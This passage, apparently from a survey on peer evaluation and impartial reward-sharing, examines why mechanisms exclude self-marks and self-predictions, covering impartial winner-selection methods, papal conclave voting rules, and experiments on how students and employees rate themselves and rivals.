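A self-prediction would not add to F's marks, so excluding it needs another justification. Carvalho and Larson's only stated reason for excluding either self-predictions or self-marks is that both would involve biased self-judgment. In the thesis, Carvalho also assumes that agents observe nothing about their own performance. The formulas suggest other reasons, which Carvalho and Larson do not state.

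In the model, F forecasts A's marks by updating the common prior on its own opinion of A. F has no mark for itself, so it can only use the prior to forecast its own marks. If every division between 1s and 2s is equally likely under that prior, F would forecast that half its marks will be 2s. Every other agent would give the same forecast about itself, however well or badly it had worked, so the designer would learn nothing from asking.

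This follows from what the model leaves out and isn't true of real teams. Dev expected 20 points from each colleague because none of them had seen him working at night. If a richer model let agents observe their own work, or their colleagues' reactions to it, a self-prediction would carry information.

A more practical concern is that a self-prediction could influence the marks F receives. The information score compares how common a mark is with the average forecast, which currently includes only the forecasts of F's raters. They forecast the following proportions of 2s for F:

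| Forecaster | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2s for F | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Their geometric mean is about 0.64 (ignoring the small adjustment for zeros). If F's own forecast were included and F claimed to expect only 5 per cent 2s, the mean would fall to about 0.42. Four of F's five raters gave F a 2, and the information score for that rating would rise from ln(0.8 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 0.23 to ln(0.8 ÷ 0.42) ≈ 0.65. With a weight of 100 and scores averaged over five colleagues, each of those four raters would earn about 8.5 more. A, who gave F a 1, would earn about 3.3 less.

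F would thus make good marks more profitable for its raters by pretending to expect bad ones. Participants don't see one another's reports, so this could help F only if its raters knew or guessed its forecast before choosing their marks. F could announce its forecast, or raters could learn over several rounds that people always forecast low marks for themselves.

F would pay for the lie through its own prediction score. If F really expects 80 per cent 2s and says so, its prediction score is zero when that turns out to be right. If it says 5 per cent, its prediction score is

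0.8 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.2) = −1.91

If this counted like F's other scores, F would lose about 38. The most it could gain is 17.86, by persuading A, the only rater who gave it a 1, to give it a 2. But every rater would then have given F a 2, so its forecast would score even worse and the penalty would rise to about 60. At a weight of 100, F would therefore lose more from the lie than it could gain.

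F's false forecast could benefit F at a lower weight. A's mark for F affects A's own share only through A's truth-telling score, so reducing α reduces what A stands to gain from either mark but doesn't change which one is better for A. The false forecast therefore influences A's choice as much as before. At a weight of 7.9, F's penalty would be only about 4.7 even after A switched marks, while the switch would still be worth 17.86 to F. F would gain overall if A was close enough to indifferent for the false forecast to change A's mark.

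The concern matters less in a large group. If a hundred raters' forecasts had a geometric mean of 0.64, adding F's forecast of 0.05 would lower it only to 0.62. Prelec's original formula is an exception because it does not adjust for zeros, so a single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero however many people took part.

A simple remedy is to score F's forecast of its own marks but leave it out of the average. The forecast then cannot change anyone else's reward for marking F. A proper scoring rule by itself rewards honest self-predictions, as it does honest forecasts about others. In one respect, a self-prediction is safer than the forecasts the mechanism already collects. F gives A one of the five marks it is trying to predict, so F can help that forecast come true. F has no such control over its own marks as long as it cannot mark itself.

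Scoring F's forecast separately would slightly unbalance the budget. The raters' scores on a question add up to zero because the same people supply both the marks and the forecasts. F would add a zero or negative prediction score, with no information score to offset it. If F forecast 5 per cent, about 38 of the reward would be left unspent, and the designer could divide it equally among the other five agents. None of them could increase this amount by changing their own forecasts.

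The risk of manipulation is a reason to keep self-predictions out of the average, but not to avoid asking for them. A proper scoring rule does not correct sincere errors, which are a separate problem.

### The mechanisms before and after

Carvalho and Larson proposed related mechanisms in 2010 and 2012. All of them leave out reports about oneself, but they collect different kinds of reports, so the exclusion serves a different purpose in each.

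| Mechanism | Marks for others | Forecasts of others' marks | Reports about oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, peer evaluation | Yes | No | No self-marks |
| 2010, peer prediction | No | Yes | No self-predictions |
| 2011, truth serum | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| 2012, for strangers | Yes | No | No self-marks |

The 2010 peer-evaluation mechanism is the points-splitting rule that resembles the bonus form for Ana's team. Carvalho and Larson introduced it alongside a peer-prediction mechanism, in which agents give forecasts instead of marks. Each agent forecasts how many of a colleague's raters would give each possible mark if asked. The mechanism turns each forecast into an average mark and uses these averages to set the colleague's grade. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score each forecast against the average of the other forecasters' predictions.

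There is a strong reason to exclude self-predictions here, because forecasts take the place of marks. If F could forecast that everyone would give it the top mark, the forecast would raise F's grade directly, just as a self-mark would. In the 2011 mechanism, forecasts no longer count towards grades, so this reason no longer applies. The exclusion remains, with a nearly identical justification, and may simply have been carried over from the earlier design.

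The 2010 peer-prediction mechanism also pays out the whole reward only if every agent gets the highest possible grade and score. Carvalho simulated a variant that asks for marks and works out the forecasts from them, and it paid out only about 5,500 of a 10,000 reward. Carvalho and Larson chose the truth serum in 2011 partly because most alternatives that asked for less information did not balance the budget.

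Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, name two drawbacks of their 2011 mechanism. It needs a large population, and agents have to make forecasts as well as give marks. The new mechanism needs only four agents, and they only give marks. It scales the marks in the same way but replaces the truth serum with a different score.

When F marks A, the 2012 mechanism infers a forecast from the mark. It assumes that F initially thought A was equally likely to deserve any mark from 1 to *M*. After forming an opinion, F should believe that another rater will give the same mark with probability 2/(*M* + 1) and each other mark with probability 1/(*M* + 1). The mechanism picks another of A's raters at random and scores the inferred forecast against that rater's mark. On a ten-point scale, F scores 0.256 if the two marks match and 0.074 if they don't.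 To balance the budget, the mechanism then subtracts an average of other raters' scores that F's mark for A cannot affect.

F does best by reporting its honest opinion because, if F has no other information, that is the mark another rater is most likely to give. The authors therefore limit the mechanism to strangers. If F thinks A deserves a 9 but knows from past projects that others usually give A a 6, F is more likely to match another rater by writing 6. The truth serum is meant to avoid rewarding such conformity, because a popular mark earns a high information score only if it is more popular than people forecast.

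Agents in the 2012 mechanism make no predictions, so there are no self-predictions to exclude. The mechanism still excludes self-marks, again to avoid biased self-judgment. As in 2011, self-marks would undermine the proof of honesty even if every agent judged its own work without bias.

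## Why participants can still gain by misreporting about others

Leaving out self-marks stops Ben from awarding himself points, but he may still be able to gain by lying about Ana, depending on how marks are converted into money. Under the team's original rule, he gains nothing by lying because he collects $3,000 whatever he writes about the others.

Suppose the whole $12,000 goes to the person with the most points, with ties settled by lottery. If everyone fills in the form as before, Ana wins with 140 points. But if Ben lowers Ana's score from 50 to 10 and raises Dev's from 20 to 60, all four finish on 100 and Ben has a one-in-four chance of winning the $12,000. Nobody scores themselves under either rule, so both are self-excluding, but only the original rule is impartial.

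### When leaving out self-marks is enough

Olckers and Walsh illustrate the problem with three people, a, b and c, who compete for one prize. They may nominate as many of the others as they like but not themselves, and the person with the most nominations wins. Their honest lists are:

- a nominates b and c
- b nominates c
- c nominates a and b

(The survey's printed list for c leaves out b, but the tie it describes requires c to nominate b.) With two nominations each to a's one, b and c each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If c nominates only a, b falls to one nomination and c wins outright.

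c has two nominations whether it lies or not. Self-exclusion stops people from changing their own totals, which is enough if the outcome depends on nothing else. A prize also depends on the totals of rivals, and c can change those. Holzman and Moulin make the same point about choosing the person with the most votes, which isn't impartial however the designer breaks ties.

Leaving out self-evaluations is enough to stop participants gaining by misreporting when each one divides a fixed share of the reward among the others, as in the original bonus rule, although such a division can misstate contributions even when everyone is honest. It is also enough when a student's grade is the average of the marks her classmates give her on a fixed scale, provided she cares only about her own grade. If she wants to come top of the class, she has a reason to mark the best students down.

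Grading relative to the best performer creates the same temptation. Suppose each team member's grade is their points as a percentage of the highest total. Dev has 60 points and Ana has the highest total, 140, so his grade is 43 per cent. If he cuts the points he gives Ana from 40 to 14 and raises those he gives Ben and Carla from 30 to 43 each, the highest total falls to 114 and his grade rises to 53 per cent.

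### Evidence that people mark rivals down

The creativity contest showed that people don't always cheat when they can. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) tested whether people would underrate their rivals. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend thirty minutes printing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated the quality of one envelope from each box from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count and rate all the envelopes.

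Students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In half the groups, the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25. The researchers varied whose assessments counted, using either the experimenter's alone or the average of the experimenter's and the seven other students'. No student's assessment of their own work affected their pay.

Without a bonus, students credited one another with slightly more output than the letter carrier did. When their assessments helped decide who won a bonus, they credited one another with about two fewer adjusted envelopes. Olckers and Walsh note that students did this more by lowering quality ratings than by undercounting envelopes, which is more obvious.

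Students also underrated one another by almost one envelope when there was a bonus but only the experimenter's assessment counted, so lying could not help them. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.09). If the effect is real, competition itself makes people harsher, and removing the material incentive to mark rivals down would not remove all of the bias.

The threat of being underrated also reduced output. Students produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes each when rivals' assessments counted towards the bonus. The published version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm's *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), reports that contests increased effort only in the absence of such "office politics".

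The way a prize is awarded can affect how people score their rivals. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (2016), Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing had people create artworks and review one another's. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* describes the game, which had 144 participants, as a simplified version of scientific publishing. According to Olckers and Walsh, participants gave direct competitors lower scores than other peers when winners had to split a prize. When every winner received the same prize and the number of winners was unlimited, participants scored direct competitors and other peers similarly. Competition also led to more innovative and varied work.

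Evidence from a real workplace is harder to interpret because researchers don't know what ratings the employees deserved. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) studied 7,778 ratings from a Chinese professional services firm between 2010 and 2014. The ratings covered 153 employees in seven departments, on a scale from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, employees had to be rated in the top half of their rank within their department and meet objective requirements, such as project experience and length of service.

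The researchers compared ratings from colleagues of the same rank, who were potential rivals for promotion, with ratings from everyone else. The table shows their estimates relative to the rating that someone of another rank would give an employee who had not met the objective requirements.

| Rater | Employee has not met the requirements | Employee has met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Different rank | 0 | +0.17 |
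| Same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Meeting the requirements for promotion raised an employee's ratings from people of other ranks by 0.17 points but lowered ratings from same-rank colleagues by 0.33. The estimates suggest that most of the distortion came from same-rank raters' generosity towards colleagues who could not yet be promoted, rather than from the denigration of qualified rivals that Huang and colleagues describe. Same-rank raters gave qualified colleagues only 0.06 points less than other raters did. This generosity still hurts qualified employees, because promotion depends on their position relative to others.

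The figures adjust for lasting differences between employees, but they cannot prove that raters were being strategic, because people of the same rank may see different parts of a colleague's work than people of other ranks do. Any strategic rating had little effect on the overall ratings, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ratings from people of other ranks. A firm worried about sabotage could stop counting ratings from direct rivals.

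### Favours to friends and exchanged marks

Participants can also lie to help one another. Olckers and Walsh describe a field experiment by Hussam and colleagues in which 1,345 entrepreneurs in India ranked their peers. When their reports affected who received a business grant, the entrepreneurs favoured friends and family, and the reports became much less accurate.

An impartial rule prevents a participant's report from affecting his own outcome, but he may still gain by misreporting about others. If he wants a friend to win, he has a reason to exaggerate the friend's merits under any rule that uses his report. Impartiality also removes a deterrent to such favours, because nominating a friend cannot reduce his own chance of winning, as it might in an ordinary contest.

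Impartiality also does not protect the original bonus rule from the side deals that worried Carvalho and Larson. Neither Ana nor Ben can raise their own payment directly, but they can agree to give each other all their points. If they do, Ana's payment rises from $4,200 to $5,700 and Ben's from $3,000 to $4,800, while Carla's falls from $3,000 to $900 and Dev's from $1,800 to $600.

Li, Louis and colleagues (2024), in *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments*, tested whether people exchange high marks without an explicit agreement. In their online experiment, a die roll stood in for each player's performance. Only the player's assessor saw the roll, and could report any score from 0 to 5. The reported score determined the player's earnings. Honest reports would average 2.5.

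When two players assessed each other at the same time, they gave an average of 2.88. When they took turns, the first averaged 3.05 and the second 2.79. The difference between 3.05 and 2.88 was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that people inflate marks to earn a favour. There was better evidence that people return favours, because each extra point from the first player was associated with about 0.16 more from the second. This association appeared only when the two were assessing each other.

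The effect is modest, but these players interacted only once. Colleagues who review one another every year have more time to reach an understanding. Keeping marks secret makes a deal harder to enforce, because Ana cannot check whether Ben kept his side of it.

Another defence is to reward people whose marks agree with everyone else's. Merrifield and Saari proposed this for telescope time, where applicants would rank one another's proposals and improve their own position by agreeing with the consensus. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes two concerns about such systems. Merrifield and Saari feared their system might favour conservative, mediocre work. Naghizadeh and Liu, who analysed a pilot at the US National Science Foundation, argued that even two colluding researchers could do significant harm.

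### Choosing one winner impartially

Suppose each participant cares only about winning and must nominate exactly one other person. Ana nominates Ben, Ben and Carla nominate Ana, and Dev nominates Carla. The person with the most nominations wins, so Ana wins with two. Ben could nominate Dev instead, which would leave everyone with one nomination and give Ben a one-in-four chance of winning.

The partition method removes this temptation by separating the voters from the candidates:

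1. Divide the participants at random into two equal groups.
2. Toss a coin to decide which group will supply the winner.
3. Count only the nominations that this group receives from the other group.
4. Choose the candidate with the most counted nominations, and break ties by lottery.

If Ana and Dev form one group and the coin selects it, Ben and Carla are the voters. Both nominated Ana, so she wins. If the coin selects Ben and Carla's group, Ana and Dev are the voters. Ben and Carla get one nomination each, so a lottery decides between them. In either case, the people whose nominations count cannot win.

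Across all possible groups and coin tosses, Ana wins 42 per cent of the time, Ben and Carla 25 per cent each, and Dev 8 per cent. Dev can win without any nominations because he and Carla may be the candidates while Ana and Ben, who nominated each other, are the voters.

Researchers usually judge such methods by the winner's average number of nominations as a share of the most-nominated person's. Here the winner has 1.33 nominations on average and Ana has two, so the share is 67 per cent. The partition method guarantees only 25 per cent. The most-nominated person is in the selected group half the time, and when she is, on average at least half of her nominations come from the other group. The winner must have at least that many.

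The permutation method, which Fischer and Klimm introduced, ignores fewer nominations. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, set out its steps:

1. Put the participants in random order. The first becomes the provisional winner, with a score of zero.
2. Take the next person and count their nominations from people earlier in the order, ignoring any from the provisional winner.
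3. If that number is at least as high as the provisional winner's score, the new person takes over. Their score now includes any nomination from the person they replaced.
4. Repeat until everyone has had a turn. The last provisional winner gets the prize.

Suppose the order is Carla, Ben, Ana, Dev. Carla starts with a score of zero. Ben also has zero, and a tie is enough to replace her. On Ana's turn, Carla's nomination of Ana counts, but Ben's does not because he is the provisional winner. That one nomination beats Ben's score of zero, so Ana replaces him. Ben can no longer win, so his nomination now counts too and Ana's score becomes two. Dev has no nominations, so Ana wins.

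A nomination therefore affects the result only once the person who made it can no longer win. Across the 24 possible orders, Ana wins 12 times, Ben and Carla win six times each, and Dev never wins. The winner has 1.5 nominations on average, which is 75 per cent of Ana's two.

When participants may nominate any number of people, including nobody, the permutation method guarantees 50 per cent. Olckers and Walsh use a two-person example to explain why no impartial method can do better. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ana, has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning. If Ana withdraws her nomination of Ben, impartiality requires her chance to stay the same. She now has the only nomination but still loses at least half the time.

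Cembrano and colleagues proved that the permutation method guarantees two-thirds when everyone must nominate exactly one person. They also found that combining it with another rule guarantees slightly more. The table gives the guarantees for choosing one winner and the limits on what any impartial method could guarantee.

| Nominations allowed | Method | Guaranteed share | Limit for any impartial method |
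|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Partition | 25% | 50% |
| Any number | Permutation | 50% | 50% |
| Exactly one each | Permutation | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| Exactly one each | Combined method | 66.9% | 72.4% |

The exact fractions in the last row are 2105/3147 and 76/105. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, still give 66.9 per cent as the best known guarantee for this case. They also show how an outside guess, perhaps an expert's, about who has the most nominations can help. The designer puts the person guessed last in the order, so that almost all of her nominations count. If each participant nominates exactly one person, a correct guess ensures that the winner has as many nominations as anyone, but a wrong one lowers the guarantee from two-thirds to half.

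Having more prizes also helps. Alon and colleagues found a method whose guarantee approaches 100 per cent as the number of winners grows. Restrictions on who can win together make the task harder, as when a funder must choose projects that fit within a budget. In *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024) give a method for budget limits that guarantees one-third of the best possible total when each participant makes one nomination.

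All these guarantees describe the worst case. Bousquet and colleagues found a method that comes close to 100 per cent when the leading candidate has enough nominations. But impartial methods can choose the wrong person even when everyone is honest. In the four-person example, Ana is the clear favourite but loses half the time under the permutation method. If few people would actually lie, choosing the person with the most nominations may give better results.

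### What an impartial rule has to give up

Holzman and Moulin studied rules that use no lottery, always choose one winner and ask each participant to nominate one other person. They proved that no impartial rule of this kind can guarantee both that:

- the winner has at least one nomination
- a person nominated by everyone else wins

With three people, no impartial rule can provide the second guarantee, even without the first. Suppose Ana nominates Ben, Ben nominates Carla and Carla nominates Ana. If Ana had nominated Carla instead, Ana and Ben would both have chosen Carla, so Carla would have to win and Ana would lose. Under an impartial rule, Ana's nomination cannot affect whether she wins, so she must also lose in the original case. The same argument rules out Ben, who could have nominated Ana, and Carla, who could have nominated Ben, so nobody can win.

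In larger groups, a rule can provide either guarantee but not both. One of Holzman and Moulin's rules names a default winner in advance and ignores that person's nomination. Anyone else wins if they get counted nominations from at least half the group, and if nobody does, the default winner wins. This rule guarantees that a unanimous favourite wins, but the default winner can win without any nominations. A different rule lets one participant's nomination choose the default winner. This guarantees that the winner has a nomination, but that participant can never win, even if everyone else nominates him.

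Holzman and Moulin also designed a version for groups of at least seven that spreads influence more evenly. They divide the group into districts, and anyone nominated by a majority of their own district becomes a local winner. Everyone else's original nominations then determine which local winner is selected. The rule still needs a default winner in case no district has a local winner.

The theorem limits how many nominations a rule without a lottery can guarantee the winner, as a share of the most anyone received. If someone with no nominations can win, the guaranteed share is zero. Otherwise, someone whom everyone else nominated must sometimes lose. The only nomination left is that person's own, so the winner has one nomination and the loser has *n* − 1. The guaranteed share is therefore at most 1/(*n* − 1), or one-ninth in a group of ten.

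Lotteries make these failures less frequent but don't remove them. When everyone nominates one person, the winner under the permutation method always has at least one nomination. But if Ben, Carla and Dev all nominate Ana, she still loses whenever the lottery puts her first in the order, which happens a quarter of the time.

A designer can avoid the conflict by allowing more than one winner. Tamura and Ohseto's rule gives a prize to the person with the most nominations and to anyone who is one nomination behind and nominated that person, because such a runner-up would otherwise regret being honest. With at least four participants, the rule is impartial and provides both guarantees, but it may award several prizes. In the four-person example, Ben and Carla are each one nomination behind Ana and both nominated her, so all three win.

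### How the papal conclave deals with votes for oneself

The designer can also allow a vote to produce no winner. In a papal conclave, the cardinals keep voting until one of them receives two-thirds of the votes. If they cannot vote for themselves, each ballot is impartial. A cardinal wins if enough of the others vote for him, and his own vote cannot change that number. Withholding his vote from a rival cannot make him win either, because he needs two-thirds of the votes however the rest are divided.

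Olckers and Walsh report a result by Mackenzie that supports this kind of rule. Mackenzie considered impartial rules that use no lottery, can work with anonymous ballots, treat all candidates alike, elect a unanimous favourite and never penalise a winner for getting an extra vote. The only rules that meet these conditions elect anyone who reaches a fixed threshold above half of the votes and otherwise elect nobody.

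Allowing self-votes breaks impartiality, because a cardinal who is one vote short in a papal election can elect himself. Pope Gregory XV banned self-votes in 1621. Each cardinal wrote his own name and his choice on his ballot, then folded and sealed the part with his name. Officials needed to check the names only if someone had exactly the minimum number of votes needed to win, because only then could a self-vote have decided the result.

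In 1945 Pius XII removed the voters' names from the ballots, which made the ban unenforceable. He also raised the required majority by one vote, to two-thirds plus one. John XXIII restored the two-thirds rule in 1962, Paul VI brought back the extra vote in 1975, and John Paul II removed it again in 1996.

With 120 cardinals, two-thirds is 80 votes. The table shows how many votes a candidate needs from the others under each rule.

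| Rule | If he votes for himself | If he votes for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, self-votes banned | Not allowed | 80 |
| Two-thirds plus one, self-votes possible | 80 | 81 |
| Two-thirds, self-votes possible | 79 | 80 |

The extra vote neutralised a self-vote in the sense that nobody could win without 80 votes from other cardinals, but it did not make the election impartial. A candidate with exactly 80 votes from the others would win only if he voted for himself, so the rule put a cardinal who declined to do so at a disadvantage.

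Benedict XVI (2013), in *Normas Nonnullas*, kept the threshold at two-thirds of the cardinals present and voting, without the extra vote. If a long series of ballots fails, the cardinals must choose between the two men who received the most votes in the previous ballot. The finalists cannot vote, and the winner still needs two-thirds of the votes. Like the partition method, the run-off separates voters from candidates, so no finalist can vote for himself or against his rival.

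The ballot that selects the finalists has no such protection. A cardinal in third place can vote tactically to push a rival out of the top two, just as c did by dropping b. A ban on self-votes would not prevent this, nor would it stop a cardinal from withholding his vote from a rival who is close to two-thirds of the votes, in the hope of winning a later ballot himself.

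## What happens when self-evaluation is allowed or forbidden

The most direct way to test the effect of excluding self-evaluations is to run the same mechanism with and without them. Grieder and Schuhmacher did this in a laboratory in 2022 with 200 business students, comparing how well the two designs motivate people to work. They knew of no earlier research that had made this comparison.

### A bonus pool under four sets of rules

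The researchers formed 50 groups of one manager and three employees, who stayed together for eight rounds. Every round had the same stages:

1. Each employee received 40 points, worth five cents each, and chose how many to spend on effort. Each point of effort added 1.5 points to the group's bonus pool and half a point to the manager's pay.
2. The employees saw how much effort each of them had made, while the manager saw only the total. Each employee then privately proposed how to divide the pool.
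3. The employees received their bonuses and saw how much their colleagues got.

Two rules differed between groups. In some groups, employees could propose a bonus for themselves, while in others they had to divide the whole pool between their two colleagues. In some groups a formula set the bonuses by averaging the three proposals, and in the rest the manager read the proposals and decided how to divide the pool. This gave four conditions, with 12 or 13 groups in each.

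If employees are purely selfish and the formula lets them include themselves, each proposes to keep the whole pool and ends up with a third of it. An employee then gives up 1 point for each point of effort and gets back only 0.5, so nobody should make any effort.

When employees cannot include themselves, the formula is impartial, so the incentive to work depends on how they divide the pool among their colleagues. If they divide it at random, each point of effort still brings back only 0.5 on average. If they divide it in proportion to effort, working hard can be worthwhile. Suppose two employees each spend all 40 points. The third gets a bonus of 60 by doing the same and nothing by making no effort, so full effort by everyone is an equilibrium. But if only one employee works, her 40 points create a pool of 60 and she gets back only 40, because her own proposal has to give its third of the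 pool to the two colleagues who did nothing.

The researchers called a bonus fair if it equalled what the employee had added to the pool. The last two columns of the table give the average distance between the bonus and that amount, in points.

| Who set the bonuses | Could employees include themselves? | Effort (out of 40) | Error in proposals | Error in final bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Yes | 19.6 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
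| Formula | No | 27.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Manager | Yes | 19.7 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Manager | No | 19.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

Forbidding self-allocation raised effort by 7.8 points, or about 40 per cent, with the formula (*p* = 0.009), but made no difference with a manager (*p* = 0.98). The evidence that the ban works better with a formula than with a manager is weaker than it looks from these two results. Grieder and Schuhmacher used a one-sided test for that difference, because they had predicted its direction, and got *p* = 0.041. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.08.

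Employees who could include themselves were greedy, but much less so than selfish employees were predicted to be. They gave themselves more than their effort justified in 59 per cent of proposals and claimed the entire pool in 12 per cent. The formula partly cancelled out these claims, so the final bonuses were closer to fair than the proposals were.

In the first round, employees in all four conditions made about the same effort. Effort then rose only in the groups that combined the formula with the ban. By the last round, 56 per cent of employees in those groups were spending more than 30 points, compared with 14 to 18 per cent in the other groups. Employees seem to have responded to the bonuses they saw over several rounds rather than to the rule itself.

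Employees in these groups also rated their bonuses as fairer. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the remaining differences in effort were no longer significant, which fits their view that people work harder when they expect fair bonuses. But the employees gave the ratings after the last round, and spending eight rounds in a hard-working, well-paid team may have led them to judge its bonuses more kindly.

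### How managers lost the benefit

The proposals that managers received under the ban were nearly as accurate as those that went into the formula, and the difference was not significant. If the managers had averaged these proposals, the bonuses would have missed the fair amounts by 6.0 points on average. The actual bonuses missed by 11.3 points, so the managers' own judgement added 5.3 points of error. When employees could include themselves, averaged bonuses would have missed by 9.1 points and the actual ones missed by 10.7, so the managers' judgement added only 1.5 points.

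Grieder and Schuhmacher think that managers found proposals without self-allocations harder to interpret. In their example, A, B and C deserve 30, 60 and 90 points from a pool of 180. If honest employees can include themselves, all three submit exactly that division. If they can't, they submit these proposals:

| Proposal from | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 72 | 108 |
| B | 45 | – | 135 |
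| C | 60 | 120 | – |

Nobody has lied, but no two proposals agree on what anyone should get. The manager can still work out the fair bonuses from the ratios. According to A, B deserves two-thirds as much as C, and according to B, A deserves one-third as much as C. If C's bonus is *x*, then

*x*/3 + 2*x*/3 + *x* = 180

and *x* is 90. A manager who doesn't see this has to reconcile 108 with 135 by feel.

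Earlier research by Bol found that managers are more likely to rate everyone near the middle when assessments are complicated. The managers in the experiment did this under the ban on self-evaluation. Compared with the average of the proposals, they gave less to employees who had worked hard and more to those who had not. They moved 48 per cent of bonuses further from the fair amount and only 18 per cent closer to it. When employees could include themselves, the managers moved 44 per cent of bonuses further away and 41 per cent closer.

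This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it by varying only how hard the proposals were to interpret. The evidence that managers added more error under the ban is also borderline (*p* = 0.050, again in a one-sided test).

A firm could save its managers the algebra by calculating the fair bonuses from the ratios for them, but an employee's proposal would then help determine his own bonus. The formula avoids this by always letting each proposal determine the same share of the pool, though it slightly underpays the hardest workers. In the experiment, this added only 0.8 points to the average error.

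### The same student marks counted in two ways

Excluding self-ratings can change a student's grade by removing her own rating from the calculation and by changing how her teammates rate her. Johnston and Miles measured only the first effect. Their psychology students rated themselves and one another, knowing that all the ratings would count. The researchers then recalculated each student's contribution index, the number that multiplied the student's report mark, without the self-ratings.

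The change was small for most students, and the two versions of the index had a correlation of 0.945. But the range of the index widened from 0.56–1.26 with self-ratings to 0.27–1.42 without them. An index of 0.56 turns a report mark of 60 into 34, while 0.27 turns it into 16.

Much of the difference among the lowest scores comes from the weakest contributors' self-ratings. One student received 5 and 2 points out of 21 from two teammates, but gave everyone in the group, including himself, all 21. His average was 9.3 with his own rating and 3.5 without it, so if his teammates were right about him, counting self-ratings protected a free rider.

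Students in the same group also agreed more about who had contributed most when the researchers left out self-ratings. Average agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 (no agreement about the ranking) to 1 (complete agreement). Greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, since teammates can share a mistaken impression. The tutors' marks for the written reports are a rough outside check, and by that measure leaving out self-ratings did not help. The index's correlation with the report marks was 0.48 with self-ratings and 0.43 without them.

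Teachers have also disagreed about which students lose when self-ratings count. Johnston and Miles cite Lejk and Wyvill's finding that able students tended to rate themselves lower than their peers did, so that counting self-ratings would penalise them. Johnston and Miles found the opposite in their own class, where the quarter of students with the best reports rated themselves about one point higher than their teammates did, and the quarter with the worst reports rated themselves 0.8 points lower. Falchikov had argued for excluding self-ratings because they agreed poorly with peers' ratings, but her comparison involved only four students.

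Johnston and Miles decided to keep self-ratings in later years. They thought learning to reflect on one's own work mattered more for students than the small difference self-ratings made to most grades.

### Three years of a university course

A recalculation cannot show whether students would have rated their teammates differently under a ban. The economics course that Ma and colleagues studied offers some evidence, because its teacher required self-marks in the first two years and forbade them in the third. The data cover 2,376 students in 415 groups, most with five or six members. A student's contribution factor was the average mark she received divided by the highest average in her group, and it multiplied all or part of the group's project mark.

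When students had to mark themselves, they gave themselves more than they gave their teammates on a ten-point scale, by an estimated 0.63 points in 2016/17 and 0.43 in 2017/18 after adjusting for sex and exam results. Almost nobody gave themselves 10 and everyone else 0, as a student who cared only about her own grade would have done.

Men's self-marks exceeded their teammates' marks by more than women's did. In 2016/17, men gave themselves 9.83 on average and received 8.59 from teammates, while women gave themselves 9.69 and received 9.14. In a group of six where everybody takes part, the self-mark is one of six marks, so counting it would have raised the average man's result by about 0.2 points and the average woman's by about 0.1.

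The ban could matter far more for an individual free rider. The course instructions used the example of Charlie, who does little work, gives himself 9 and receives 0 and 1 from his two teammates. Excluding his self-mark lowers his contribution factor from 0.37 to 0.06 and his mark for the assignment from 49 to 38.

The table shows the average marks students gave their teammates and the percentage of students who did not take part in the peer review.

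| | 2016/17, self-marks required | 2017/18, self-marks required | 2018/19, self-marks forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from men | 9.37 | 9.48 | 9.45 |
| Marks from women | 8.95 | 9.31 | 9.30 |
| Men abstaining | 26.1% | 16.1% | 7.7% |
| Women abstaining | 10.4% | 11.1% | 7.7% |

The clearest change after the teacher banned self-marks was that fewer men abstained, particularly men with weak exam results. Ma and colleagues suggest that some of these students had abstained to avoid judging themselves, which would have threatened their self-image. They also consider that weaker students may have cared less about their grades, but this would explain only why they abstained more often, not why fewer of them abstained after the ban.

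The ban cannot have caused the whole fall from 26 to 8 per cent, because most of it happened while self-marks were still compulsory. The course also changed in other ways. In 2016/17, the contribution factor applied to an assignment worth 30 per cent of the course mark. From 2017/18, it affected at most 12 per cent of the course mark, because the assignment counted for less and part of it received a separate individual mark. In 2018/19, the instructions also promised the full contribution factor of 1 to any student who was the only one in their group to submit marks, which may have encouraged some students to take part.

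Students were also not assigned to the different rules at random. Each year had a new class, which may have been more diligent or friendlier than the last. The last two years are easier to compare because the course changed less between them. The same instructor taught and marked throughout, and the groups in those two years were similar in size, sex composition and the spread of their exam results. Between those years, abstention fell by about eight percentage points among men and three among women.

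### How people marked one another without self-marks

The fourth premise in the case for excluding self-reports was that doing so does not distort the remaining reports. In Ma and colleagues' theoretical model it does, because students who cannot raise their own marks give their teammates lower ones.

In the model, students want to do well relative to their group but dislike lying. A student gains one unit for each point she takes off a teammate's mark, and a lie of *d* points costs her

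(*d* + 1)^θ − 1

where θ measures how much she dislikes lying. If θ is 0, lying costs nothing. If θ is 2, taking two points off a teammate gains her 2 units and costs her 8, so she doesn't do it. This trade-off is the same whether or not she also marks herself. The ban only removes a more profitable lie, since in a group of six each extra point she gives herself improves her position against five people at once.

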